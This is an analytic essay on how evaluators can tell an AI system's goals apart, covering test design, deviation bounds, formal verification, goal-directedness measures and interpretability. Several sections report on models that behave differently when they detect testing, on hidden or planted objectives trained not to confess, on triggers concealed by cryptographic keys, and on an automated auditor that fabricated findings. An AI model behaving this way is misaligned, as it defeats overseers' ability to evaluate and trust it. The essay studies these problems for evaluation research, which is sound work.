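Other systems store what they have learned about the world in their parameters. A heating controller may have learned from past records when electricity is cheap and when people are at home. Testers could retrain two copies on opposite records, one with cheap electricity in the morning and people at home in the evening, the other with these times swapped. If the controller aims to heat the building when electricity is cheap, the first copy would heat it in the morning and the second in the evening, while the reverse would happen if it aims to heat the building when people are home. As with the invented documents, the retraining might also change the controller's goal.

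### Goals missing from the list

These methods can only separate goals that the evaluator has thought of. Suppose the planner actually minimises the number of traffic lights. The main road had the fewest lights on all 200 original journeys, but the ring road has the fewest on the first new journey and the hill road has the fewest on the second. The planner takes those roads, and the company's calculation assigns a 96% probability to the wrong goal.

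No result from those two journeys could have exposed the mistake. Each journey has two routes, so there are four possible pairs of results, and each pair fits one of the goals on the list. A third journey would make eight patterns possible, and only four of them would fit an error-free planner with a listed goal.

The company could choose a third journey on which all four goals predict the main road and the main road has the most traffic lights. The formula would never select this journey, because its expected information about the four goals is zero. Yet if the planner repeatedly left the main road on journeys like this, the company would know that its list of goals was incomplete. Rainforth and colleagues warn that Bayesian experimental design accounts for uncertainty among the listed hypotheses but not for the possibility that all of them are wrong. In bad cases, the method keeps choosing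 similar tests and never finds the problem. Evaluators therefore have a reason to set aside some tests for checking the list.

The language-model study has the same limitation. Højmark and colleagues compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European law. They acknowledge that something they left out, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour, might influence the models more than the grader does.

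Even with a complete list, the evaluator must be able to create a situation in which the goals predict different behaviour. This can be impossible if the goals differ only in conditions that nobody can safely or convincingly reproduce. It is also difficult if a hypothesis is too vague to make a prediction. "Copy past drivers" does not predict a route on an invented map unless the testers also specify which past journeys the planner would treat as similar. To distinguish copying past drivers from minimising time, the company needs logged journeys on which drivers took a slower route than they could have, because both goals predict the same route when drivers took the fastest one.

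## What does a long record without deviations prove?

Testers who cannot create situations in which rival goals would lead to different behaviour can still count how often a system does something unexpected. Suppose the delivery company defines a deviation as any route that is not the fastest, and the planner produces none on 200 journeys. The company can use this record to estimate an upper limit on how often the planner deviates, but only for journeys like those in the test.

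### The rule of three

Let r be the unknown rate of deviations. If the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no deviation in n tests is (1 − r)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, testers set this chance to 5%:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − r) = −2.996. When r is small, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so

r ≈ 3/n

By the "rule of three", the 95% upper bound on the rate of something that has not happened in n tests is 3/n. Drug regulators rely on this rule for side effects that no trial participant has had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces it to 1975 in the medical literature. The 99% bound is 4.6/n.

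The table applies the rule to a system that makes 10 million decisions a year.

| Tests without a deviation | 95% upper bound on the rate | Deviations a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 150,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 10 |

A perfect record on 3,000 tests is therefore compatible with about 27 deviations a day. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, because the rule gives only an upper limit. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how many tests it takes to see a deviation at a given rate. If a system deviates in 0.1% of cases, testers will need 1,000 tests on average to see the first deviation, but 2,996 tests for a 95% chance of seeing one.

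As with estimates of ability, repeated runs of one journey count as a single test if the planner always returns the same route. The testers must also notice the deviations. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask, when a drug trial reports no side effects, how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If testers notice only half the deviations, the upper bound doubles to 6/n.

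### Conditions that are rare in tests but common in use

The bound also assumes that the tests are a random sample of the conditions in which people will use the system. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose tests include very little snow, and an owner who lives where it snows on nearly every trip. Suppose the car completes 200 test drives without a fault, and ten of them are in snow. For driving in snow, n is 10, and the exact formula gives an upper bound of 26%. If none of the drives is in snow, the record sets no limit on how often the car fails in snow.

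Srivastava also calculates how badly such tests can mislead. Imagine two systems, one always safe and one that becomes harmful only under a certain condition. The condition holds in a share ε of tests and a share δ of real use, and it raises the average harm by L. For at least one of the two systems, any method of estimating the average harm in use from m random tests has an average error of at least

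(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

Suppose a car always crashes in snow, and it snows on one test drive in 2,000 but on every real trip. After 200 tests, this error is at least 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 20,000 tests, the formula gives a minimum of almost zero, because the tests will almost certainly have included snow.

Testers who suspect that snow matters can test the system in snow. If they have no such suspicion, choosing tests cleverly may not help. Srivastava constructs systems whose harmful inputs are scattered so irregularly that every new test, however the testers choose it, has the same small chance ε of hitting one. A designer could even hide the condition that triggers harmful behaviour behind a cryptographic key, so that no practical search would find it.

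### Conditional goals and the problem of induction

A conditional goal matches the intended goal except when some condition holds. For example, a planner might minimise time unless every road on the map is slower than 10 km/h, in which case it minimises fuel. If the company never tests such a map, this planner and an ordinary time-minimiser will produce identical records, however long the testing goes on.

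In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article for Scientific American, the philosopher Marcus Arvan (2025) argues that this makes it impossible to show that a language model has the right goals. He points out that a model can learn an effectively infinite number of functions, while researchers see it in only a tiny share of the situations it could meet. It might learn to tell humans the truth, or to tell the truth only until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026 and then lie to achieve its own goals. All the evidence from before that moment fits both functions. The date has now passed, but any later date creates the same problem. Arvan applies the same argument to research on models' internal workings, and concludes that society can keep AI systems in line only as it does people, through policing, military force and social incentives.

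The argument also applies to systems much smaller than language models. Suppose a system has 1,000 possible inputs and two possible outputs for each. After testers try 200 of the inputs, 2⁸⁰⁰ different rules for the other 800 still fit the results.

But the same objection applies to everything people learn from experience. *Trans-Humeanism*, a short essay on AI safety and induction, recalls David Hume's point that past sunrises do not guarantee another one. In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman sharpened the problem by inventing the word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain future date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet nobody expects emeralds first examined after that date to be blue. If testing were worthless whenever a rival hypothesis fit the data, engineers could not trust a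 bridge that had stood for a century. Arvan's own remedy, deterrence, would fail too, since it might also work only until a certain date.

The testers' confidence should depend on how much credence the rival hypotheses deserve, not on how many there are. Suppose the testers think it 99% likely that the planner simply minimises time, and give the remaining 1% to conditional goals that their tests would not reveal. Infinitely many such goals can share that 1%, if the first gets half of it, the second a quarter, and so on. After a perfect record the odds are still 99 to 1, because the planner would produce that record under any of these goals. Arvan is therefore right that more tests of the same kind would not help. But the testers may have good reasons, from outside the tests, for starting at 99%.

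For a narrow system, some of these reasons are very strong. A planner that has no clock and keeps no memory of earlier journeys cannot change its behaviour on a particular date. Simplicity is also a stronger argument here than it was against Armstrong and Mindermann's odd explanations, because those all produced the same policy, whereas a planner with a conditional goal has a different policy that usually takes longer to describe.

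These reasons do not apply to every untested rival. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin had learned to move right, which is arguably simpler than finding a coin and earned full reward throughout training. Testers should therefore worry more about simple goals that training never separated from the intended one than about rules with arbitrary conditions, such as a date.

*Trans-Humeanism* adds that induction works best on things that stay the same while people study them, and that AI companies keep changing their models. A planner with fixed parameters does stay the same, but if the company retrains it, the old record is about a different system.

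### When behaviour depends on signs of testing

A system's behaviour could also depend on whether someone is testing it. This is a more plausible condition than an arbitrary date, since tests often look different from real use. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, examines what testers can infer in that case, using these definitions:

- An evaluation regime E is a finite test procedure, and H_E is the set of interactions that testers can observe under it.
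- An alignment hypothesis is a full account of how the system behaves in every possible interaction, whether because of a goal, a set of preferences or a rule.
- The signal Z is any information the system receives that is correlated with the evaluation, such as a phrase in its instructions.
- The policy π(a | h, z) gives the probability of action a after history h and signal z. If it depends on Z, Santos-Grueiro calls the system evaluation-aware, which does not imply any understanding of what a test is.
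- A hypothesis is verifiable under E if it is identifiable from the data that E can produce.

The theorem assumes that testers observe only the finite set H_E, that some possible hypotheses have policies that depend on Z, and that two different hypotheses lead to the same behaviour throughout H_E but different behaviour elsewhere. No test within E can therefore tell those two hypotheses apart. Compliance shows only that the system belongs to an equivalence class, some members of which may misbehave outside the tests.

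The proof is short because two policies that agree on every observable interaction must assign the same probability to every possible test record. It relies almost entirely on the third assumption. The dependence on Z is a reason to think that such pairs of hypotheses exist, but the proof would also hold for pairs that differ for any other reason. The theorem's relevance to a particular system therefore depends on whether such a rival hypothesis is plausible for it.

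Santos-Grueiro illustrates the theorem with simulated agents that cross a grid containing lava. Blue guardrails always surround the bridge in the tests, but only half the time in use. One agent avoids lava whether or not it sees guardrails, while another follows the safe path when it sees them and otherwise takes a risky shortcut to save steps. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.381%.

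Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned a small language model to behave one way when its instructions announced an evaluation and another way when they announced real use. Santos-Grueiro concludes from how easy this was that a bias towards simplicity in training does not rule out such policies. That is true when the training data reward the switch, as they did here, but the experiment does not show how often a switch would develop without that reward.

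#### Could this happen in a narrow system?

Santos-Grueiro distinguishes two ways a system's behaviour can depend on signs of evaluation. In incidental dependence, the system has come to rely on some regular feature of the tests and fails without it. In strategic dependence, the system uses the signs to pursue different objectives in tests than in use. The theorem covers both, since the test record looks the same either way.

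Incidental dependence can easily arise in narrow systems. If every test journey uses last year's map, a route planner's good results may depend on something about that map. Strategic dependence requires much more. The system's inputs must contain a sign of testing, the system must be able to detect it, and something must have caused the system to behave differently when it does. A route planner that receives only a depot, an address and a map is unlikely to develop this behaviour by itself if its training always rewarded the same thing.

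People can design even a narrow system to behave differently during tests. In 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them. An engine controller is a narrow system, and no ordinary emissions test would have exposed this software.

Santos-Grueiro suggests that testers could in principle identify the true hypothesis if the system's possible policies were very restricted, for example to linear or memoryless ones. A planner known to minimise minutes + w × kilometres is restricted enough, since testers who find w can predict its behaviour everywhere. A lack of memory would not be enough by itself, because a memoryless planner can't count its journeys but could still react to something unusual in the current map.

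The testers can also remove the signs. Santos-Grueiro derives the limit

V ≤ √(2I)

where V is the largest possible difference between tests and use in the probability of any set of actions. I is how much the system's inputs reveal about whether it is in a test, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If I is 0.005, the probabilities can differ by at most 10 percentage points. If the company draws its test journeys at random from real ones and presents them in the same format, I is zero for each journey, and a planner without memory must deviate equally often in tests and in use. The rule of three then applies to real use as well, until the city's roads or traffic change.

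### Conditions that nobody can test

Some conditions are too dangerous to create in a test. *The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that this gives capable AI systems a clue that they are being tested, and that evaluators cannot remove it. An evaluation has to be safe, but a useful deployed system must have some power to affect the world, and therefore to do harm. Evaluators can simulate a deployment to see whether the system notices the difference, but the simulation has to be safe too.

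This is less of a problem for many narrow systems. A collision-avoidance controller that reads only distances, angles and speeds can receive the same numbers from a simulator as from two real aircraft, so engineers can test a near-collision without endangering anyone. However, the simulator must reproduce what real sensors would report, including their faults, and engineers can't simulate conditions they haven't thought of.

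Otherwise, evaluators have to extrapolate from safe conditions to dangerous ones, as Voudouris and colleagues propose. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain that when evaluators test for dangerous capabilities, failure at a safe substitute task is reassuring only if any system that could do the dangerous task could also do the substitute. If there is another way to do the dangerous task that the evaluators have not foreseen, the reassurance is false. They want regulators to make developers publish and justify such assumptions, and to halt development if the justification is inadequate.

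For goals, the corresponding assumption is that a system that would deviate in the dangerous condition would also deviate in at least one safe condition. Suppose the company finds that its planner treats one kilometre as worth two minutes on every journey with a delay of up to an hour. The company might reasonably use this finding to predict the planner's choices in a flood that causes three-hour delays, but a planner that ignores distance once delays exceed two hours would have given the same results.

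### Checking every input

A conditional goal can stay hidden only while some conditions remain untested, and a narrow system may have few enough inputs to test them all. Suppose a heating controller reads 60 possible indoor temperatures, 100 outdoor temperatures and 24 hours of the day. A computer could run through all 144,000 combinations very quickly. If the controller is deterministic and has no memory, the results are a complete record of its possible behaviour, and the rule of three is no longer needed.

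When a system has too many possible inputs to test individually, engineers can sometimes use formal verification, a mathematical proof that the system's outputs meet a stated requirement for every input in some range. Researchers have closely studied how to verify ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict. The original version looks up its advice in a table of over 2 GB, which is too large for older aircraft computers, so researchers compressed the table into 45 small neural networks that take up about 3 MB. Each network has 300 hidden neurons and five inputs, which describe the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft.

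*Reluplex* (2017) points out that checking such a network on a finite sample cannot rule out that some other input leads to wrong advice and a collision. A verifier instead searches for any input that would break the requirement. Each hidden neuron outputs either zero or the value it receives, so the network is made of many linear pieces, and the verifier can use algebra to rule out whole regions of inputs at once. If it rules out every region, it has proved that the requirement holds.

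*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) gives one such guarantee, that the network advises "clear of conflict" for every input within a distance of 0.28 from a certain point in the five-dimensional input space. Searches can also reveal faults. *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (2021) found an input that made one of the networks violate a safety requirement, and an input that made another network violate a different requirement.

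Engineers can also redesign a network to make it easier to check. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) added a first layer that rounds each input to a point on a grid, then ran the network on every grid point. Five inputs with 50 values each would give 312.5 million points. The rounding makes the advice slightly less accurate, but it means that exhaustive testing amounts to a proof.

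Guarantees about single pieces of advice do not rule out a collision, because an aircraft follows a sequence of advice. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) proved that two simplified systems, based on early versions of the real ones, were safe over whole encounters. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that no such proof yet covered every starting position for the ACAS Xu networks. Such proofs also depend on a correct model of how the aircraft move.

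All these results date from 2017 to 2021 and concern very small networks. Many narrow systems have far more inputs. A city map with 10,000 roads and 100 possible speeds on each allows 100¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ combinations of speeds. Engineers must also state the requirement precisely. "Never return a route more than 10% slower than the fastest" is precise enough, but for a tumour-detection model, nobody can define "mark every tumour" in terms of pixels.

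Even a complete proof would not identify the network's goal. If engineers knew the network's advice for every possible input, they would know its whole policy, but Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that this policy would still fit many combinations of goal and planning method. The goal might be to prevent collisions, or only to reproduce the scores in the table. An aviation authority may not need to know which, because the proof holds in either case. But the proof covers only the network the engineers checked, so if they retrain it for faster aircraft, they will have to prove the new network safe as well.

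## What can decide between goals when behaviour cannot?

Engineers could check a collision-avoidance network's output on every input and still disagree about its goal. Some philosophers would say the engineers have nothing left to disagree about. Others would look for the answer inside the network or in the record of its training.

### Is there anything left to decide?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, an observer applies the laws of physics. From the design stance, the observer assumes the thing works as its makers intended. From the intentional stance, the observer credits it with beliefs and goals, and expects it to do whatever would serve those goals if the beliefs were true. For Dennett, a system has a goal if the intentional stance reliably predicts its behaviour, even if no particular thing inside the system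 corresponds to that goal.

The simplest case is a thermostat, which we can describe as wanting the room at 20 °C and turning on the boiler because it believes the room is colder. If an engineer connected the same switch to a float in a tank, it would control the water level, so nothing in the switch itself makes its goal about warmth rather than water. Dennett argued that fewer rival descriptions of a system's goal fit as the system gains more senses and more ways to act. Narrow systems have few of either, so many descriptions may fit them equally well.

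On Dennett's view, there is still a fact about which description fits the delivery company's planner, even if nobody runs the test. Time-minimisers and distance-minimisers take different routes when the main road is slow, and a disposition includes what a system would do in conditions that never occur. On this view, a difference between goals is empty only if it would never show in behaviour under any conditions. For example, if one planner's scores and search are both the reverse of another's, the two always take the same routes, so neither description is truer than the other.

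A common objection to Dennett's view is that a mere list of answers would have goals. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. The usual response, that such a table would need too many entries to exist, fails for some narrow systems, since the original ACAS Xu looks up its advice in a table. A follower of Dennett can accept that the table and a network that gives the same advice are equally goal-directed.

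The main rival view is that a goal is an internal state that causes behaviour. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) uses a looser version of this idea, in which a "cognitive pattern" is any computation inside an AI that influences its actions. It could be as simple as a rule to grab any rubbish that appears in the centre of a camera's view. On the internal view, the two planners with reversed scores do have different goals, because one stores high scores for short journeys and the other for long ones. This difference matters in practice if the company keeps the scores but replaces the search.

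### Putting a number on goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a formula. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the improvement in prediction that an observer gains by assuming that a system pursues a certain goal, compared with guessing at random. For a single decision it is

MEG = max over β of the average of [ln π_β(a) − ln(1/k)]

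where a is the action the system takes, k is the number of actions available and π_β is the Boltzmann-rational policy for that goal. The observer uses whichever β predicts best, so the measure does not assume that the system is competent. For a series of decisions, the observer adds up the terms.

In the paper's example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese, and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting policy also gives that move a probability of 0.8, so the average log-probability of the mouse's choices is −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

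MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a small grid where an agent tries to reach a target square without falling off a cliff. As they made the agent's moves more random, the score fell towards zero. It also fell when they enlarged the target from one square to as many as four, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. When they searched for the best-fitting goal instead of using the one they had set, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest target squares, so it behaved as if its goal were to reach only those.

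The measure shows how well a goal fits, but not always which goal is right. On the 200 original journeys, with three routes each, the route planner gets the maximum score, ln 3 ≈ 1.10 per journey, whether the goal is minimising time, distance or fuel. A system that reliably does the worst thing for a goal also scores as highly as one that reliably does the best. On the heavy-traffic journey, which has only two routes, a planner that always takes the ring road scores 0.69 for both minimising time and minimising distance, although the ring road is longer. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative when the system does worse than chance.

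A system that behaves much the same way in every test can score highly without having a goal. Suppose a heater's valve has jammed open, so the heater stays on at every temperature. If the observer considers every goal that depends on room temperature, "make the room as hot as possible" predicts the heater perfectly, and the jammed heater scores 0.69 per reading, the same as a working thermostat. Testing more temperatures would not help, because a device that sought maximum heat would also stay on at all of them. The tester would have to change what the valve does, so that opening it cools the room. A heat-seeking device that registered the change would close its valve, whereas the jammed valve would stay open. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions on a system may help to separate its true goals from those that only fit its behaviour in one set of conditions, but they leave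 this to future work.

The score also depends on what the observer measures. Every deterministic system gets the maximum score when measured against its own actions. A route planner, for example, can have the "goal" of taking whatever route it takes. A planner that avoids traffic lights may get a misleadingly low score if the observer doesn't count them. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat MEG as a measure of the evidence that a set of variables provides about goal-directedness, so a low score doesn't show that a system has no goal.

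### Can anyone measure a goal objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can decide between goals that behaviour doesn't distinguish. They argue that a measurement like MEG shows only how well an observer's model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

Their best argument concerns how finely to specify a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, something yellow or relief from hunger. An observer can split each description further and has no formula for when to stop. A tester can check some of these differences by swapping the cheese for another yellow object or feeding the mouse first. Others would never affect what the mouse does, and someone who shares Dennett's view can safely ignore them. But an evaluator has to choose a level of detail before testing, and a narrow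 system may take too few inputs to allow the tests that would justify the choice.

Another of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples is less convincing. In a grid without cheese, every strategy is equally good at getting cheese, so they say a wandering mouse is indistinguishable from one looking for cheese. MEG gives both mice a score of zero. They object that zero is also the highest possible score in that grid, but zero is the right score if MEG measures evidence about a mouse's goal, because the grid provides none.

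A score can depend on the observer's model without being arbitrary. Anyone who uses the same variables will calculate 0.19 for the mouse, and the planner's route on a slow main road doesn't depend on how anyone describes it. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that such measures can be useful if people state the assumptions behind them and apply them only in suitable settings.

They also criticise the view that goals are internal states. Two systems can pursue the same goal by different mechanisms, so an internal pattern that marks the goal in one may be absent from the other. A goal can also depend on facts outside the system. A mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may be searching for cheese without any internal state that represents cheese.

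To support this criticism, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained a second classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. It did no better than chance, and they conclude that networks do not directly encode their goals. That conclusion is too strong, because they used simple classifiers to read the weights and acknowledge that the choice of classifier may explain the failure. The networks also only sorted points into two groups, which is a weak example of having a goal. An investigator studying one network needs to find something in it that changes its choices when altered, whether or not the same code works for other networks.

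### Reading the design

Sometimes a system's design makes it unnecessary to infer anything from behaviour. *AI Behavioral Science* (2026), a research agenda by a large group of social and computer scientists, points out that behaviour "can be read off the design" of a robotic vacuum cleaner or a rule-based recommender. Anyone can list such a system's possible actions and find the algorithm that chooses between them, so there is no need to study its behaviour. The methods in the paper are for systems such as language-model agents, whose possible actions are open-ended and whose workings developers do not disclose.

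If a programmer wrote the route planner by hand, the company could open the code and find the line that calculates the quantity the planner minimises. If that quantity is minutes, the company could rule out distance and fuel without any test journeys. Tests would still be useful for catching faults such as an old map, which that line would not reveal.

But a narrow system doesn't always have a readable design. A chess network chooses from a short list of legal moves, yet nobody can read its strategy from its millions of weights, even if its developers publish them all. The same is true of a route planner that learned from experience. Its developers know the architecture and the training reward, but the rule that picks the route came from training.

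For systems that researchers cannot read in this way, *AI Behavioral Science* recommends estimating an "as-if" objective, the one that best accounts for the observed choices. It warns that this objective is identified only for the contexts in which the system was observed.

### Looking inside narrow networks

Researchers who inspect a trained network usually start with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the network carries the information, but not that the network uses it. For example, a route planner that minimises distance could also calculate travel time without using it to choose a route. Researchers therefore also change the internal activity and check whether the system's choices change as expected.

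In 2023 Mini, Turner and colleagues did this with a maze-running agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese was always in a small area in the upper right corner. The researchers found 11 channels in the middle of the network that tracked the cheese's position. When they altered the activity in these channels to mark a different square, the agent often went there instead, though their control was only partial. They concluded that the network pursued different goals in different contexts, and that these channels corresponded to one of them.

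This is probably the closest anyone has come to finding a goal by inspecting a narrow network. Behaviour had suggested that such agents ignored the cheese and went to the corner, but the cheese still influenced this agent's choices. The finding doesn't settle every question about the goal, because the channels that responded to cheese in the researchers' mazes might respond just as strongly to other objects that look like it.

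Studies of other games have found plans rather than goals. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can never pull them, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. In 2025 Bush and colleagues examined an agent that had learned the game by trial and error, with no planning procedure built in. Using probes, they could predict from the agent's internal activity which way it would later push the boxes. When they altered that activity to represent a different plan, the agent's moves changed to match.

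Jenner and colleagues had reported something similar in 2024 for the network behind Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. In positions with a clear best line of play, a probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. When the researchers disrupted the network's activity on individual squares of the board, its choice of move suffered unusually badly if the square was the destination of that later move.

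A plan shows what a system is about to do, but not which goal the plan serves. The Sokoban agent's plans end with boxes on marked squares because every level in its training rewarded that. The plans would look the same whether the agent valued finishing the level or getting each box into place. A readable plan can still help an evaluator distinguish goals that lead to the same next step but different later ones, since it may reveal the difference before the system acts. However, the evaluator needs a situation in which the goals lead to different plans.

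The delivery company could look for where its planner represents the time each road takes, then raise that value for the main road without changing the distance. If the planner switched routes, its choice would depend on time. Altering the map would usually be an easier way to test this. An internal change is more useful when testers cannot vary the inputs separately, for example if a system works out both time and fuel from a single speed reading. But internal changes can push a network into a state it would never otherwise enter, and its behaviour there may be no better evidence of its goal than a route it produces from a map it cannot process.

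### Searching for an objective that someone planted

The best way to check whether a method can find a goal is to use it on a system whose goal somebody already knows. Marks and colleagues did this in 2025. They trained a language model to exploit known biases in the automated scorer that rewards models during training, and not to reveal this objective. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model, and three succeeded.

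According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. That team also lacked access to the model's internals, since it could only send prompts and read replies. A contest with four teams cannot show how much each kind of access contributed.

In a larger comparison, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each of 56 versions of one language model one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret political loyalties. Half of the versions learned their behaviour from example conversations that showed it, and half from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess.

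The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right. The table shows its average success rate across all versions.

| What the investigator could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A second model that writes many openings of texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
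| A second model that sets up many conversations in which the target writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A second model that writes many first words for the target's own replies | 51.6% |
| Changes to internal activity meant to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools worked without access to the model's internals. Without the second model to supply variety, the same techniques were no better than chat. Access to internals helped a little in the easiest cases. For versions that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, five tools that used internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For versions that had learned from example conversations, the rate was about 34% with or without these tools.

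These figures depend on the investigator as well as the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced useful evidence that the investigator failed to use, because it seldom ran the tool, could not separate the evidence from noise or did not turn it into the right hypothesis. Success also depended heavily on how the behaviour was trained into the model. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of investigations of document-trained versions. Earlier research had found that simple inspection can sometimes recover the documents used for this type of training, so planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop by themselves.

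All 56 versions contained something hidden, and an investigator could make ten guesses, nine of them wrong, without penalty. But the delivery company's planner may have no hidden goal. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) found that an automated auditor rewarded for alarming findings learned to fabricate them. To keep false alarms low, they had to include models with nothing planted in them in the auditor's training. A small model trained with that change, and with a reward based on comparing pairs of investigations, scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for a much larger model.

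Most of these tools depend on the target's ability to produce language, so an audit of a route planner could not use them. The nearest equivalent of the second model would be a program that generates many varied maps. Many of the planted traits are also habits rather than goals, so an auditor can correctly report that a model flatters its users without establishing the purpose of the flattery.

### What training history can support

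Samples of training data were valuable in the audit by Marks and colleagues because they narrowed down what the model could have learned. Developers of a narrow system often have the complete training record, including every example and the exact reward. They can use it to ask which goals would have earned less reward than others.

If the route planner's training rewarded short times and included many journeys like the heavy-traffic one, a distance-minimiser would have scored badly, so a planner that reached nearly the best possible times on those journeys is unlikely to be minimising distance. The training record cannot distinguish between goals that earned the same reward throughout, as with the CoinRun agent whose coin was always at the right-hand end. It also cannot rule out a goal that lost reward only on journeys too rare to affect the result. The reward is evidence about the goal,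 but a system can earn it for years without having it as its goal.

A formula from evolutionary biology describes how training spreads traits that nobody rewarded. George Price introduced it in 1970 to explain changes in gene frequency, and *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to language models. Under a simple learning rule, in which an option's share grows in proportion to both its current share and how far its reward exceeds the average, it becomes

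change in average trait = η × Cov(reward, trait)

Here η is the size of the learning step, and the covariance is positive when higher values of the trait tend to occur with higher reward. Suppose the route planner is partway through training and still tries all three routes of the original journey. The reward is minus the journey time in minutes, and η is 0.1.

| Route | Time | Distance | Share before the step | Share after the step |
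|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 12 min | 6 km | 50% | 61.5% |
| Ring road | 15 min | 9 km | 30% | 27.9% |
| Side streets | 19 min | 7 km | 20% | 10.6% |

The average time falls from 14.3 to 13.6 minutes, as intended. The reward doesn't include distance, but the average distance also falls, from 7.10 to 6.94 km, because faster routes tend to be shorter.

The covariance is zero if the trait never varies. Once the planner takes the main road on every run, more training on this journey cannot favour either time or distance as the goal. Low variance across repeated runs therefore limits what training can select, just as it limits what testers can learn from mistakes. Selection also cannot strengthen or remove a trait that the system never displays during training, because the covariance is again zero.

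Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that an AI system may lose extra reasoning that it never uses in training, if it develops that reasoning at all. This applies to conditional goals, such as minimising fuel only when every road is slower than 10 km/h. Selection on reward could not remove an unused rule that has no effect on reward, so something else would have to weaken it, such as a training method that penalises large weights or the side effects of learning other things. The stronger part of the argument is that the system would have had no reason to develop the rule. This is good reassurance about a planner trained from scratch on one task, but weaker reassurance about a system built from a model with long and varied earlier training.

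Researchers have begun to study more generally which traits training favours. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research and three other organisations, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers have checked it against real training runs.

*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes an AI system more likely to seek reward for its own sake. In the model, reward-seeking can start out very unlikely and still dominate by the end if the training is diverse enough, because training reinforces it in every environment but reinforces a local habit only in the environment where that habit works. By the same reasoning, training a narrow system on a single task does little to favour a general goal, so local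 habits, such as staying on main roads, are the greater concern for its developers.

Such predictions give a starting probability for each goal, but testers still have to check them. Højmark and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made o3 side more with its grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. So the same broad type of training can have different results in different models.

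When two goals earn the same reward, the learner's own tendencies determine which one it pursues, as when Langosco and colleagues' agent chose the yellow gem over the red line. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* studies these tendencies by training agents in more than 100 different ways and testing them in over 250 new environments. A developer of small, narrow systems could afford to do the same. The delivery company could train a hundred planners from different random starts on its usual journeys, then count how many save time and how many save distance when the main road is slow. If 90 of them saved time, the company would have evidence on which to base its starting probabilities for the next planner, instead of giving each of its four hypotheses 25%.
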